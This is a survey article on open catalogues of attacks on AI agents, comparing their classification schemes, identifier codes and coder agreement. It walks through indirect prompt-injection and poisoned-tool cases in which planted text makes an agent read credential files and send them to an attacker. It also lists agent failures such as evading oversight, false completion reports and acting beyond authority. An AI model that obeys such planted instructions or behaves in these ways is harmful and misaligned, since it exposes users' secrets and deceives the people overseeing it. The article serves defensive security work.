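# Open Catalogues of Attacks on AI Agents: Classes, Variant Identifiers, Detection and Control Mappings

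## What an agent attack catalogue is and why there are several

An agent attack catalogue is a published, maintained list of ways to attack an AI agent. Each entry has a name, an identifier and a description, and most also point to ways to detect the attack and safeguards against it. The format comes from ordinary computer security, where analysts have long used MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' aims and methods that MITRE (2026), the American non-profit behind it, describes as grounded in real-world observation. MITRE and Microsoft began a sister catalogue for AI in 2020. Most agent-specific material dates from 2025 and 2026, and its publishers include standards bodies, a network-equipment company and some very small groups.

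### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, keeping state and acting on the results. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines it similarly, as a system with at least one generative model and some "scaffolding", the conventional software that gives the model its tools. The three US agencies write "super intelligence" where other publishers write AI.

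The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text. Its context is everything it takes in at one step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the documents and results accumulated so far. Tools are functions that the scaffolding runs when the model's output calls for them, such as reading a file or sending an email. Memory is text that the software saves and puts back into the context later, sometimes in another session. Many tools also need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems. Some agents also exchange messages with other agents, which the receiving agent takes in as more text.

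These parts form a loop, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The software processes the model's output, for instance by choosing a function and filling in its arguments, then adds the result to the context. The model continues from there.

Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic developed with an open-source community. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, explains that a host application, such as a coding assistant, runs one or more clients, each connected to a server that offers tools, data and ready-made prompts. The client can ask the server what it offers while the agent is running, so the tool descriptions are text that somebody else supplies. The MCP specification warns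 developers to treat those descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Untrusted content can reach an agent through web pages, emails, shared documents, tool descriptions, saved memories and other agents. GenSecAI's *Trust Boundaries*, part of the documentation of one of the smaller catalogues, places a trust boundary between the agent and all outside people, channels and web sources, and traces how a failure there spreads to the agent's tools and stored secrets. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, the protocol makes untrusted content more dangerous because it turns the LLM from a passive processor of text into a component that can use command-line privileges to act on context that may be hostile.

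According to NIST, LLMs do not receive data and instructions in separate channels. An attacker can therefore place instructions where the developer expected only data. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker controls something the agent reads on the user's behalf.

### From a web page to a stolen password

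GenSecAI's threat model includes an example of indirect injection and cites a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. The agent can open web pages for its user, read local files and send data over the network. An attacker publishes a page containing a hidden instruction, and the user asks the agent to summarize it. The agent fetches the page, and its full text, including the hidden instruction, enters the context alongside the user's request. The model treats the instruction as if the user had written it and produces a call to the file-reading tool, naming a file that holds cloud credentials. The scaffolding runs the call and returns the file's contents. The model then calls the network tool, which sends the credentials to an address the attacker chose.

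The theft works only if one agent has all three abilities. GenSecAI therefore recommends restricting which files the agent may read, allowing outbound traffic only to approved addresses, and putting extra protection on credential files. These remedies limit what the agent can do after the malicious text has worked, but they don't detect the text itself.

### Weakness, vulnerability, technique, incident, control

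Every tool in that example worked as intended, which makes the example awkward to describe in the older vocabulary of computer security. That vocabulary has separate terms, and separate public lists, for things that people discussing AI agents often treat as one.

A weakness is a type of mistake made in building software or hardware, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists these types. One is SQL injection, in which a program passes a user's text to a database in a way that makes the database run part of it as a command. NIST compares prompt injection to this decades-old flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns a number to each one that is publicly disclosed. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's aim, and a technique is a way to achieve it, whatever the product.

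In US law, an incident is an event that unlawfully puts data or a computer system at risk of being exposed, altered or made unavailable, or is about to do so. Violations of security law or policy also count. NIST, NSA and CISA quote this definition. A control, such as the approved-address list in the example, is a safeguard that prevents, detects or contains an attack, or repairs its damage.

CoSAI's paper shows how easily vulnerabilities, attack techniques and incidents are confused. It introduces three cases as "significant security incidents", but only one is plainly an incident. One case is a vulnerability in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, which allowed users to gain extra privileges through MCP and affected over 100,000 sites. It has a CVE number and was patched on 18 June 2025. Another is a technique demonstrated by researchers, who showed that text planted in a support ticket could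 cause an AI coding tool to expose private tables in Supabase, a database service, through a connected MCP server. The incident involved Asana, a maker of work-management software. In May 2025 a fault in the separation between customers let data cross from one organisation to another, affecting up to 1,000 enterprises. CoSAI's summary mentions no attacker.

The Supabase case also shows why an attack on an agent may have no CVE. A CVE needs a flaw in an identifiable product, ideally one that its maker can fix. CoSAI attributes the exposure to excess tools and privileges, which result from how someone set up the system. The remaining cause is that the model mixes data and instructions, and no vendor has a patch for that. CoSAI argues that existing risk frameworks assume components behave predictably according to predefined logic, whereas MCP places an LLM at the centre of security decisions.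 A vendor can still decide to treat a given injection as a defect in its own product and request a CVE for it.

Ordinary bugs still matter. Of the 34 numbered threats in CoSAI's list, 19 are conventional, such as path traversal and stolen tokens. Eight are known threats that take a different or stronger form under MCP, and only seven are specific to the protocol. Scanning an agent's software for known CVEs is still necessary, but it does little to show whether a web page can redirect the agent.

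What belongs in an attack catalogue also depends on the distinction between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. ("Control" here means control over the agent.) They count actions that follow from a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. Under this definition, the theft of the credentials is a cybersecurity incident, while an agent that breaks into a server on its own initiative has caused a control incident and possibly also a cybersecurity incident.

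### What people do with a catalogue

The most basic use of a catalogue is to give each attack a shared name. If two companies describe the same attack in different words, it is hard to count their reports together. A shared name also makes it clear when a tester's finding, an analyst's alert and an engineer's fix concern the same attack.

Designers use a catalogue as a checklist, asking whether their system is open to each attack. Testers choose attacks from it to try. MITRE (2023) lists threat assessment, internal red teaming (authorised attacks on one's own system) and reporting attacks that others have not seen among the uses of its AI catalogue. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) adds selecting threats by industry and appetite for risk, and directing security budgets. People who monitor running systems also need a description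 of what each attack looks like in logs or traffic, and people who choose safeguards need to know which controls address it.

A single entry can serve all these readers. In GenSecAI's *AI Agent Threat Taxonomy*, the entry for prompt injection has a one-sentence description, four narrower variants, three detection methods and the codes of three controls. GenSecAI also classifies prompt injection as tampering and elevation of privilege under STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for sorting threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

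### The main catalogues and their publishers

MITRE ATLAS is the oldest catalogue. Microsoft and MITRE released it with IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and it took its present name the following spring (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). It follows the format of ATT&CK but accepts a wider range of evidence, including realistic demonstrations by red teams as well as observed attacks. An early case study described an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million. Agents were added later. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, much of it focused on agents and LLMs.

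OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its top-ten lists of web application risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list helps people who build and defend agents decide where to look first. A longer document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, underlies the list. OWASP started it in 2025 and updated it to match the shorter list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the ten "are not theoretical risks". Their announcement names an example for six of them, but none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

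OpenSSF's *SAF-MCP*, formerly SAFE-MCP, adapts the ATT&CK method to attacks on systems that use a single protocol, MCP. OpenSSF is the Linux Foundation's body for open-source security. Work had begun by September 2025, when *SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025), a post on a personal blog, described the ultimate goal as letting security chiefs and engineers answer whether their system is "SAFE-MCP compliant". OpenSSF is well established, but its *Secure Agentic Framework* lists the SAF-MCP group as a special interest group whose status as a full project is still in progress.

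Cisco's framework, a vendor catalogue from December 2025, covers harmful content as well as attacks. Its first release has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Chang and colleagues justify it by citing a "fragmented landscape" in which each existing framework covers only part of the problem. In their comparison table, Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" on all seven dimensions and no competitor gets more than one. Cisco chose the dimensions, so this result is unsurprising. ATLAS's "No" for tools and multiple agents also looks out of date after the additions that Cunningham and Dotter describe.

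The remaining three have much less backing. OSSASAI, the Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems, comes from GenSecAI, which describes itself in *Securing the GenAI Future* as a non-profit community. The standard is mainly a set of security requirements. Version 0.2.0 (January 2026) has 30 controls in eight domains and includes the AI Agent Threat Taxonomy (AATT), which lists 21 types of threat that the controls are meant to address.

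Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open-source set of numbered rules for detecting attacks in progress, with links to ATLAS and the OWASP lists. Rule titles include agent memory manipulation and the exploitation of human approval fatigue. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, refers readers to three of the rules on the *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)* page of its AI governance framework. This gives a small project some visibility but does not show that the rules work.

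AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026), from AEGIS Operations LLC, focuses on agents that do damage because they have abilities without authority. Its maintainers argue that ATT&CK and ATLAS miss these cases because both assume a human attacker. Their standard example is an agent that deletes emails it has the ability but not the permission to delete, which is close to what the US agencies call a control incident. The maintainers take 20 of their 29 techniques from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, and four more from tests of their own plugin for a coding agent. In the study, 20 researchers spent two weeks documenting 11 kinds of failure in live agents. Two entries don't quite fit the maintainers' statement that the catalogue involves no external adversary, since one concerns instructions planted in a retrieved document and the other a false claim of authority in a crafted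 prompt.

Governments also publish attack taxonomies. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index so that each attack can be cited individually. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

Some of this variety is useful. A designer with little time needs a list of about ten risks, while an analyst writing alerts needs hundreds of precise patterns. A catalogue of attacks on one protocol can also include detail that would be too much for a general one. The rest of the variety comes from publishers who each found the others' catalogues incomplete and started again, which has left attacks without the consistent names that catalogues should provide. The web-page attack above is "indirect prompt injection" to NIST and one variant of "prompt injection" in AATT. OWASP's nearest heading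 is "agent goal hijack". CoSAI keeps "prompt injection" for text in a user's prompt and would probably file the case under "resource content poisoning", while the closest ATX-1 entry is "implicit authority acceptance". Even within OSSASAI, the code AATT-C2 means indirect prompt injection in GenSecAI's threat model and social engineering in the taxonomy itself. A citation therefore has to give the catalogue and version, and for AATT-C2 the page as well.

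## How catalogues divide attacks into classes

Catalogues use different names partly because their publishers sort attacks by different properties. An attack on an agent has an aim, a way in, a mechanism, an effect and usually a remedy, and at least one scheme is based on each of these. The choice matters in practice because, if an incident fits two classes, two analysts may count it differently and two engineering teams may each assume the other is dealing with it.

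A case from ATLAS makes the schemes easier to compare. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool*, a third-party copy of the case, describes an attack demonstrated by researchers at Invariant Labs, an AI security company. They put a tool on a remote MCP server and hid instructions in its description. When a user called the tool, the agent followed the instructions by finding and reading files that contained the user's credentials, then copying the contents into one of the tool's input parameters. The tool call sent the credentials to the remote server.

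### Four tests of a taxonomy

The usual tests come from John Howard's 1997 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on internet security incidents, which drew on earlier work by Edward Amoroso. Howard listed six, and four of them matter most here. Classes should be exclusive, so that an attack belongs to only one, and exhaustive, so that every attack belongs somewhere. Classification should be repeatable, meaning that different people put the same attack in the same class. The result should also be useful, in the sense that it teaches people something about the field. (Howard's other two tests are that classes should be unambiguous and generally accepted.)

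It is hard for a scheme to pass all four tests at once. Adding a class called "other" makes any scheme exhaustive, but the label gives no information about the attacks in it. An exclusive scheme allows only one class per attack, so much of what is true about the attack is left out. For example, the Invariant case is a supply-chain problem, an injection and a data theft.

### The attacker's aim at each stage

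MITRE sorts techniques by tactic, the attacker's immediate goal. Its *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. The two specific to AI are gaining access to a model and "AI attack staging", which covers preparation such as poisoning the target model or training a stand-in for it. SAF-MCP also sorts techniques by tactic.

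The main argument for this division is that attacks unfold in stages. An analyst who finds an attacker stealing credentials can ask how they got in and what they are likely to do next. A defence at one stage can also stop everything after it. Aims also change more slowly than methods, and some, such as stealing passwords, are much older than AI agents.

MITRE classifies each step of an attack separately, so nobody has to choose a single tactic for the whole attack. In its case studies, each step has a technique, a tactic and a pointer to the next step. The Invariant case has nine steps under six tactics: two each for resource development, execution and credential access, and one each for initial access, exfiltration and impact. Writing the hidden prompt counts as resource development, hosting the tool as initial access, and the agent's acting on the prompt as execution.

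Describing one malicious tool can take several entries. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers creating and releasing the tool, *AI Agent Tool* covers its use as a route into the victim's supply chain, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers the moment when the victim invokes it. Copying secrets into an input parameter almost exactly matches a fourth MITRE entry, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*.

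MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* has the most obvious name but fits the Invariant example less well. It covers compromising a benign tool that the agent already has to gain persistence, whereas the Invariant tool was malicious from the start. MITRE does not apply this distinction strictly, since its exfiltration entry refers readers to the same technique for malicious tools in general.

A single technique can also serve two aims. In another ATLAS case, a researcher hid a prompt in a Google document to plant false memories in ChatGPT. MITRE files sharing the document under initial access. It files the document's continued presence, which lets the prompt reach other users and later chats, under persistence. Both steps have the same technique number, AML.T0093, so the class depends on the attacker's aim at each step. This works well when researchers describe their own experiment, but an analyst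 who has only a log has to guess the aim.

The list of aims changes too. In April, ATT&CK split defence evasion into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Version 2026.07 of ATLAS still has defence evasion as a single tactic.

### The most pressing risks

OWASP's ten headings are:

- agent goal hijack (ASI01)
- tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)
- identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)
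- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04)
- unexpected code execution (ASI05)
- memory and context poisoning (ASI06)
- insecure communication between agents (ASI07)
- cascading failures (ASI08)
- exploitation of human trust in agents (ASI09)
- rogue agents (ASI10)

OWASP judges all of these to be important, but they are otherwise a mixed group. A supply chain is a route of attack, code execution is an effect, a cascade is the way damage spreads, and a rogue agent may have no attacker behind it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the entries in response to incidents, which probably explains some of the mixture.

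The Invariant attack fits at least three headings, going by the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. ASI04 covers compromised tools that alter an agent's behaviour or expose data, which describes the attack well. ASI01 covers malicious content that changes an agent's objectives, as the hidden instructions did. ASI02 covers agents that misuse legitimate tools, for instance because of poisoned inputs.

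TechRepublic's wording suggests separating ASI02 from ASI04 by whether the tool was legitimate or compromised. That test doesn't settle this case, because a compromised tool used the agent's legitimate access to files against the user. The consequences don't settle it either, because Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes data exfiltration under both ASI01 and ASI02.

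Overlap between headings is a minor fault in a priority list. OWASP wants to tell people what to work on first, and a team that meets the same attack under three headings loses only a little time. The list doesn't need to be exhaustive either, since it is short because OWASP left things out. Overlap becomes a problem when someone uses the headings for statistics. A chart of incidents by ASI number depends on how its maker classified incidents that fit several headings, and if the maker counted them under more than one, the percentages can add up to more than 100.

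### Broad effect

OSSASAI's *AI Agent Threat Taxonomy (AATT)* groups its 21 threat types under five headings, mostly by what the attack does to the agent or the system around it.

| Category | Types of threat |
|---|---|
| Coercion: making the agent do something unintended | Prompt injection; social engineering through the agent; context manipulation; history poisoning; identity spoofing |
| Escalation: going beyond the agent's intended access | Data exfiltration; memory leakage; credential exposure; tool abuse; sandbox escape; capability escalation |
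| Supply chain: attacking through software from elsewhere | Malicious plugins; compromised dependencies; abuse of updates; skill or tool injection |
| Disruption: degrading or denying service | Resource exhaustion; infinite loops; data corruption |
| Persistence: staying in the system | Configuration backdoors; malicious hooks that run on certain events; malicious code in generated files |

Five categories are few enough to remember, and the effect is often the first thing anyone knows about an incident. An operator can see that data has left or that a service has stopped well before anyone works out how it happened. Only the supply chain category describes a route rather than an effect, so an attack that arrives by that route will also fit another category.

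The Invariant attack fits several classes. It is skill or tool injection, which includes malicious MCP servers and tampering with tool definitions. It is also indirect prompt injection, and it ends in data exfiltration over a network. Because the data consisted of credentials, the attack also fits credential exposure.

OSSASAI gives no rule for choosing among the types, even though each has its own list of controls. Tool injection, prompt injection and data exfiltration have three controls each and none in common, so anyone who picks only one of these types misses six of the nine controls. The sensible way to use AATT is to record every type that applies instead of treating the types as mutually exclusive.

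Classes also overlap outside supply chains. Context manipulation includes planting false memories, and history poisoning includes supplying a false account of earlier conversations. An attack that falsely convinces an agent it agreed to something yesterday arguably fits both classes.

### Protocol surface and type of remedy

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, started from the protocol itself and divided MCP into four surfaces: the point where the user gives consent, the client, the messages and their transport, and the server. For each surface, they considered what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They then compared the candidate threats with ATT&CK, two OWASP lists and earlier research on MCP. They merged candidates that shared a root cause and a surface, and left those with different mechanisms or remedies separate. Finally, they kept only the 38 threats that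 someone had demonstrably carried out, whether in a laboratory or in production.

Going through a protocol specification piece by piece should turn up openings that nobody has used yet, which a list built from incidents cannot include. Shen and colleagues gave up part of this advantage in their last step, which removed the candidates without a precedent. As a result, they can point to some evidence for every entry.

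The four surfaces disappear from the final grouping. Shen and colleagues sort the 38 threats into five categories according to the kind of countermeasure that each needs:

- Semantic manipulation and poisoning calls for checking and cleaning the text that describes tools.
- Prompt injection and boundary breaking calls for isolating outside content in the host application.
- Identity, trust and supply chain threats call mainly for cryptographic measures, such as signed tool descriptions and mutual authentication.
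- Access control and logic drift call for enforced policies and limits while the agent is running.
- Data exfiltration and resource abuse call for monitoring of data flows and for quotas.

This arrangement suits the people who fix vulnerabilities, because each category corresponds roughly to a piece of engineering work. The Invariant attack matches two entries, MCP-10, tool description poisoning, in the semantic category, and MCP-24, data exfiltration via tool output. If the researchers had hidden their text in the description of a parameter, the first entry would have been MCP-11, "full schema poisoning". If they had published a harmless tool and changed it later, MCP-16, the "rug pull", which is an identity and supply chain threat, would have applied. The rules for merging and splitting determine which entries exist, but they don't help a user whose attack matches two of them. In this case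 it makes sense to record both, because the attack needs both fixes.

Some of the boundaries are doubtful even by those rules. Shen and colleagues define resource content poisoning (MCP-12) as instructions embedded in external content that MCP tools return, and indirect prompt injection (MCP-20) as instructions embedded in external data that the agent consumes through MCP tools. These definitions are hard to tell apart, yet the two attacks are in separate categories with separate remedies. Shen and colleagues also place conventional web vulnerabilities in the identity category when describing the categories, but in the injection category in their table of threats.

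The crosswalk to OWASP's list has similar problems. Shen and colleagues link MCP-10 to supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) but MCP-11, which they call an extension of it, to memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Moving a hidden sentence from a tool's description to a parameter's description therefore changes the attack's OWASP category, though the attack works in much the same way. The rug pull falls into several OWASP agentic categories in the document's background discussion, has no OWASP counterpart in its evaluation, and appears under ASI04 alone in the crosswalk.

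Narrow classes make gaps easier to see. Shen and colleagues checked five MCP security tools against their 38 categories and reported that the tools together cover at most 18, although the categories they list for each tool come to only ten. None of the five covers indirect prompt injection or approval fatigue, in which users see so many permission requests that they stop reading them. A comparison under the single heading "prompt injection" could have hidden the first of these gaps, because some of the tools do look for poisoned tool descriptions.

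### The agent as the source of harm

The AEGIS Initiative puts the agent in the place where MITRE puts the attacker. ATX-1 has tactics, like ATLAS, but here a tactic is a class of failure caused by the agent's own behaviour. The ten tactics are:

- authority boundary violation
- disproportionate execution
- resource exhaustion
- unauthorised disclosure
- identity and authority confusion
- governance state corruption, in which someone or something changes the agent's rules
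- propagation of unsafe practices between agents
- false reports of completion
- provider constraint opacity, in which limits set by the model's provider make tasks fail silently
- acting beyond governance interpretation, in which safeguards approve an action but misread its effect

The best reason for this view is that an agent's unauthorized action does the same damage whether a malicious web page, a vague request or the agent's own planning led to it, and a permission check can stop the action without anyone identifying an attacker.

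Two ATX-1 techniques fit the Invariant attack. One is implicit authority acceptance, in which an agent obeys an instruction because of where it appears. The other is bulk data disclosure via indirect request. AEGIS Initiative illustrates both with one episode in which an agent exported data because a document in a shared workspace contained an instruction to do so.

Each tactic has a key question. The two relevant here are whether the agent verified the authority behind the instruction and whether the recipient was authorised to receive the data. For the Invariant attack, the answer to both is no. The word "bulk" slightly favours implicit authority acceptance, since a few credential files are hardly a complete dataset, but AEGIS does not offer this as a rule.

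AEGIS gives an explicit rule for classifying actions that get past an agent's safeguards. An action counts as evasion of oversight if the safeguards never observed it, and as acting beyond governance interpretation if they observed and approved it but misinterpreted what it would do. In an example of the second class, a safeguard approves an agent's write to what looks like a file path, but the operating system opens a network connection instead. The rule calls tactic TA009 "Evade Detection or Oversight", but the AEGIS tactic list uses that number for provider constraint opacity.

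### The decisive mechanism

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to make their classes mutually exclusive. (Their review shares its main title with the study by Shapira and colleagues behind ATX-1, but is a separate work.) They screened 186 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98, including peer-reviewed papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports. Two coders independently extracted and classified the attacks, and a resolver settled their disagreements by going back to the sources. They ended up with 284 attacks, each in exactly one of eight classes.

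| Class | Attacks | What puts an attack in the class |
|---|---|---|
| C1: prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | The agent treats data as instructions |
| C2: tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | The attacker manipulates a tool or MCP interface |
| C3: memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | The attack depends on poisoned memory or a poisoned document store |
| C4: multi-agent attacks | 18 | Interaction between agents is central to the compromise |
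| C5: backdoors | 19 | A trigger activates something that the attacker implanted earlier |
| C6: computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | The attack exploits the agent's operation of a computer or execution of code |
| C7: agent skills and supply chain | 51 | The attack depends on a compromised reusable component, such as a skill or package |
| C8: goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | The attacker manipulates the choice of goals, the state of the task or the plan |

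These numbers reflect what researchers have written about. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that the numbers don't measure how common or severe the attacks are in practice.

The argument for sorting by mechanism is that everyday terms mix different kinds of fact. "Malicious skill" names what carries an attack, "poisoning" names a mechanism, and "exfiltration" names an effect. Truong-Le and colleagues assign the class by mechanism alone. They use separate fields for the carrier, the point of insertion, the condition that activates the attack, the attacker's objective and the impact.

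This lets them compare classes on other properties. In 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, the malicious content takes effect only when the agent later retrieves or recalls it, so a test confined to a single exchange can miss it. In 53 of the 70 tool attacks, the attack takes effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. Some patterns are less informative. All 19 backdoors activate on a trigger, but Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they defined the class by its triggers.

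When an attack seems to belong to two classes, Truong-Le and colleagues classify it by its "decisive" mechanism. In one of the review's examples, which is very close to the Invariant case, an attacker puts instructions in an MCP tool description, and the agent takes them for requirements and does something unauthorised. This could be C1, because the agent treats data as instructions, or C2, because the attacker manipulated the tool interface. They chose C2 because they judged the manipulation of the interface to be decisive and C1 to be the more generic description. If the agent then sends out a secret, the class stays the same, because the theft is an impact.

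The coders disagreed about a different attack, a backdoor that takes effect while an agent is using a tool. One chose C2 because the malicious behaviour became visible during tool use, and the other chose C5 because an implanted trigger caused it. The resolver kept C5, reasoning that the class depends on the cause of the compromise, not the component or stage where the harm appears.

The decision about backdoors is convincing, but the one about tool descriptions is less so. Hidden text in a tool description and hidden text in a web page both work because the model reads data as instructions. Truong-Le and colleagues treat instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs as potentially the same mechanism. Text that a tool returns can therefore count as C1, while text that describes the tool counts as C2. The main difference is where the text sits, which is the kind of fact they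 meant to record separately.

Their choice is defensible because a tool description can influence which tool the agent picks and how it fills in the arguments before any tool has run, which a web page normally can't do. Still, the attack needs both a manipulated interface and a model that confuses data with instructions, and a coder can't tell from the word "decisive" which of these two necessary conditions to prefer. If the tool had come from a public registry, there would be a case for C7 as well. Applying the rule therefore takes a good deal of judgement, and its value depends on whether different people judge alike.

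### Measuring whether coders agree

Before the resolver stepped in, the two coders had given the same class to 78.62% of 159 records, or 125 of them. They would have agreed on some of these by luck. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and for attack class it was 0.75. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. To find p_e, one takes each class in turn, multiplies the share of records that one coder put there by the share that the other coder put there, and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

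Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that the published figures imply:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.7862 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.14

Because the published kappa is rounded, the true rate of chance agreement could be anywhere from about 13% to 16%. That range is plausible for eight classes, since two coders who spread their records evenly and at random would agree 12.5% of the time, and classes of unequal size raise that figure. A kappa of 0.75 means that the coders' agreement was three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

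This is a respectable result for attacks that could often plausibly fit several classes. Still, the coders disagreed on 34 records, more than one in five, so small differences between class totals deserve little weight. The figure probably overstates how repeatable the scheme is, because it covers only attacks that both coders had picked out, and they often disagreed about what counted as one attack. Even so, it is direct evidence about repeatability. Shen and colleagues instead evaluate MCP-38 by linking it to other frameworks, which tests whether anything is missing but not whether two people would use the categories the same way.

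Percentage agreement alone can mislead. The review's coders also recorded whether each source had an empirical component, and they agreed 98.98% of the time, but kappa was approximately zero.

The figures fit 97 agreements on 98 sources. If one coder answered "yes" for all 98 and the other for 97, the agreement expected by chance is (98/98 × 97/98) + (0/98 × 1/98), or 97/98. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. That can happen even when both coders are careful, because almost every source had the same answer and they had little opportunity to show that they could tell the two answers apart. The effect is milder in the field for whether a source contained evidence about attacks, where 88.78% agreement gave a kappa of 0.28. Attack class doesn't have this problem, because no class holds more than a quarter of the attacks.

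### Several labels for one attack

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) draws on 66 studies to describe a threat along four dimensions, written as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, instead of assigning it to one exclusive class. S stands for the parts of the system affected, B for the trust boundaries through which the attack enters or spreads, P for the security properties violated, and A for the agent architectures in which researchers have tested it. Each dimension can hold more than one label.

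This scheme can classify the Invariant attack without a tie-break. One could record the agent's reasoning and its tools as the affected parts, the link between agent and tool server as the boundary, confidentiality as the property and a single agent as the architecture. Baek and colleagues argue that a single dimension hides the path of an attack, which may enter at one boundary, corrupt something else and do its damage in a third place. The architecture label shows where the evidence comes from, so a missing label means only that the selected studies didn't test the attack in that setting.

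The drawback is that the totals for each label don't add up to the number of attacks. The labels also don't record the order of events, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, whereas ATLAS records it step by step. More labels also give coders more chances to disagree, and good agreement on one field doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. The coders who reached a kappa of 0.75 on attack class reached only 0.26 on the role that each paper played.

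Truong-Le and colleagues' review uses one class for counting and separate fields for everything else, which is probably the best compromise for most purposes. People who use AATT or the OWASP list can do something similar by choosing a main heading, noting the others that apply, and writing down the rule they used to choose the main one.

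## Identifiers and the definition of a variant

Analysts usually record an attack's class as a short code. Some codes are serial numbers, while others include part of the catalogue's structure, such as the category or parent class. The added structure helps people who come across the code in a log, but it causes trouble when the maintainers rearrange the catalogue.

### Reading the codes

In AATT-C1.2, AATT is the taxonomy, C is the coercion category, 1 is prompt injection and .2 is its indirect variant. OSSASAI prints variants without the AATT prefix, as "C1.2", but anyone citing one should add it because Truong-Le and colleagues also number their classes from C1. Prompt injection is C1 in both schemes, but C2 means social engineering in AATT and attacks on tools in their review.

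MITRE uses the identifier AML.T0080 for poisoning an agent's context. AML presumably comes from the catalogue's original name, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. T marks a technique, TA a tactic and M a mitigation, and 0080 is a serial number. Three more digits identify a sub-technique. AML.T0080.000 covers poisoning an agent's long-term memory, and AML.T0080.001 covers poisoning a single chat thread. The code does not include the technique's tactic, which is persistence.

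The first two digits in OpenSSF's technique codes indicate the tactic. In SAF-T1001, tool poisoning, 10 stands for initial access. Codes for execution start with 11, those for persistence with 12, and so on. However, command and control shares 19 with exfiltration, and three techniques have numbers that don't match their tactics. For example, OpenSSF lists SAF-T2106, the poisoning of an agent's long-term memory store, under persistence, although 21 stands for impact.

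ASI01 denotes the first position in OWASP's list, so its meaning depends on the edition. Seifried points out in *SecID* that A01 in OWASP's older list for web applications means different things in the 2017 and 2021 editions. SecID, a Cloud Security Alliance project, combines publisher, catalogue, edition and item in one reference and marks some lists as ambiguous without an edition. Agent Threat Rules addresses this by writing ASI01:2026, where the year names the edition that OWASP published in December 2025.

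The project's own codes, such as ATR-2026-00075 for agent memory manipulation, contain a year and a serial number. Each code identifies a detection rule, so one attack can have many codes. The year belongs to the rule, not the flaw it detects. For example, ATR-2026-00523 covers a vulnerability with a 2025 CVE number. Companies that write private rules replace ATR with their own prefix. An example on the project's PyPI page, where Python users download the software, has a three-digit serial number instead of a five-digit one. A program that compares codes character by character would treat ATR-2026-001 and ATR-2026-00001 as different rules.

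OpenA2A's *AI Agent Threat Matrix* (2026) names its 34 attack classes in words. SOUL-POISON means planting malicious instructions in files that govern an agent's behaviour, such as SOUL.md. NEMO-CRED-LEAK means exposed credentials in the product NemoClaw. Such names are easier to remember than numbers, but including a product in the name creates overlap because a sandbox escape in NemoClaw fits both NEMO-SANDBOX-ESCAPE and SANDBOX-ESCAPE. OpenA2A also has 57 numbered techniques, whose first digit gives the stage of the attack. For example, T-2001 (direct prompt injection) is in stage 2 (initial access) and belongs to three of the 34 classes.

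### When an entry moves

| Identifier | What the code contains | Effect of moving the entry |
|---|---|---|
| AATT-C1.2 | Category, type and variant | A new category or type means a new code |
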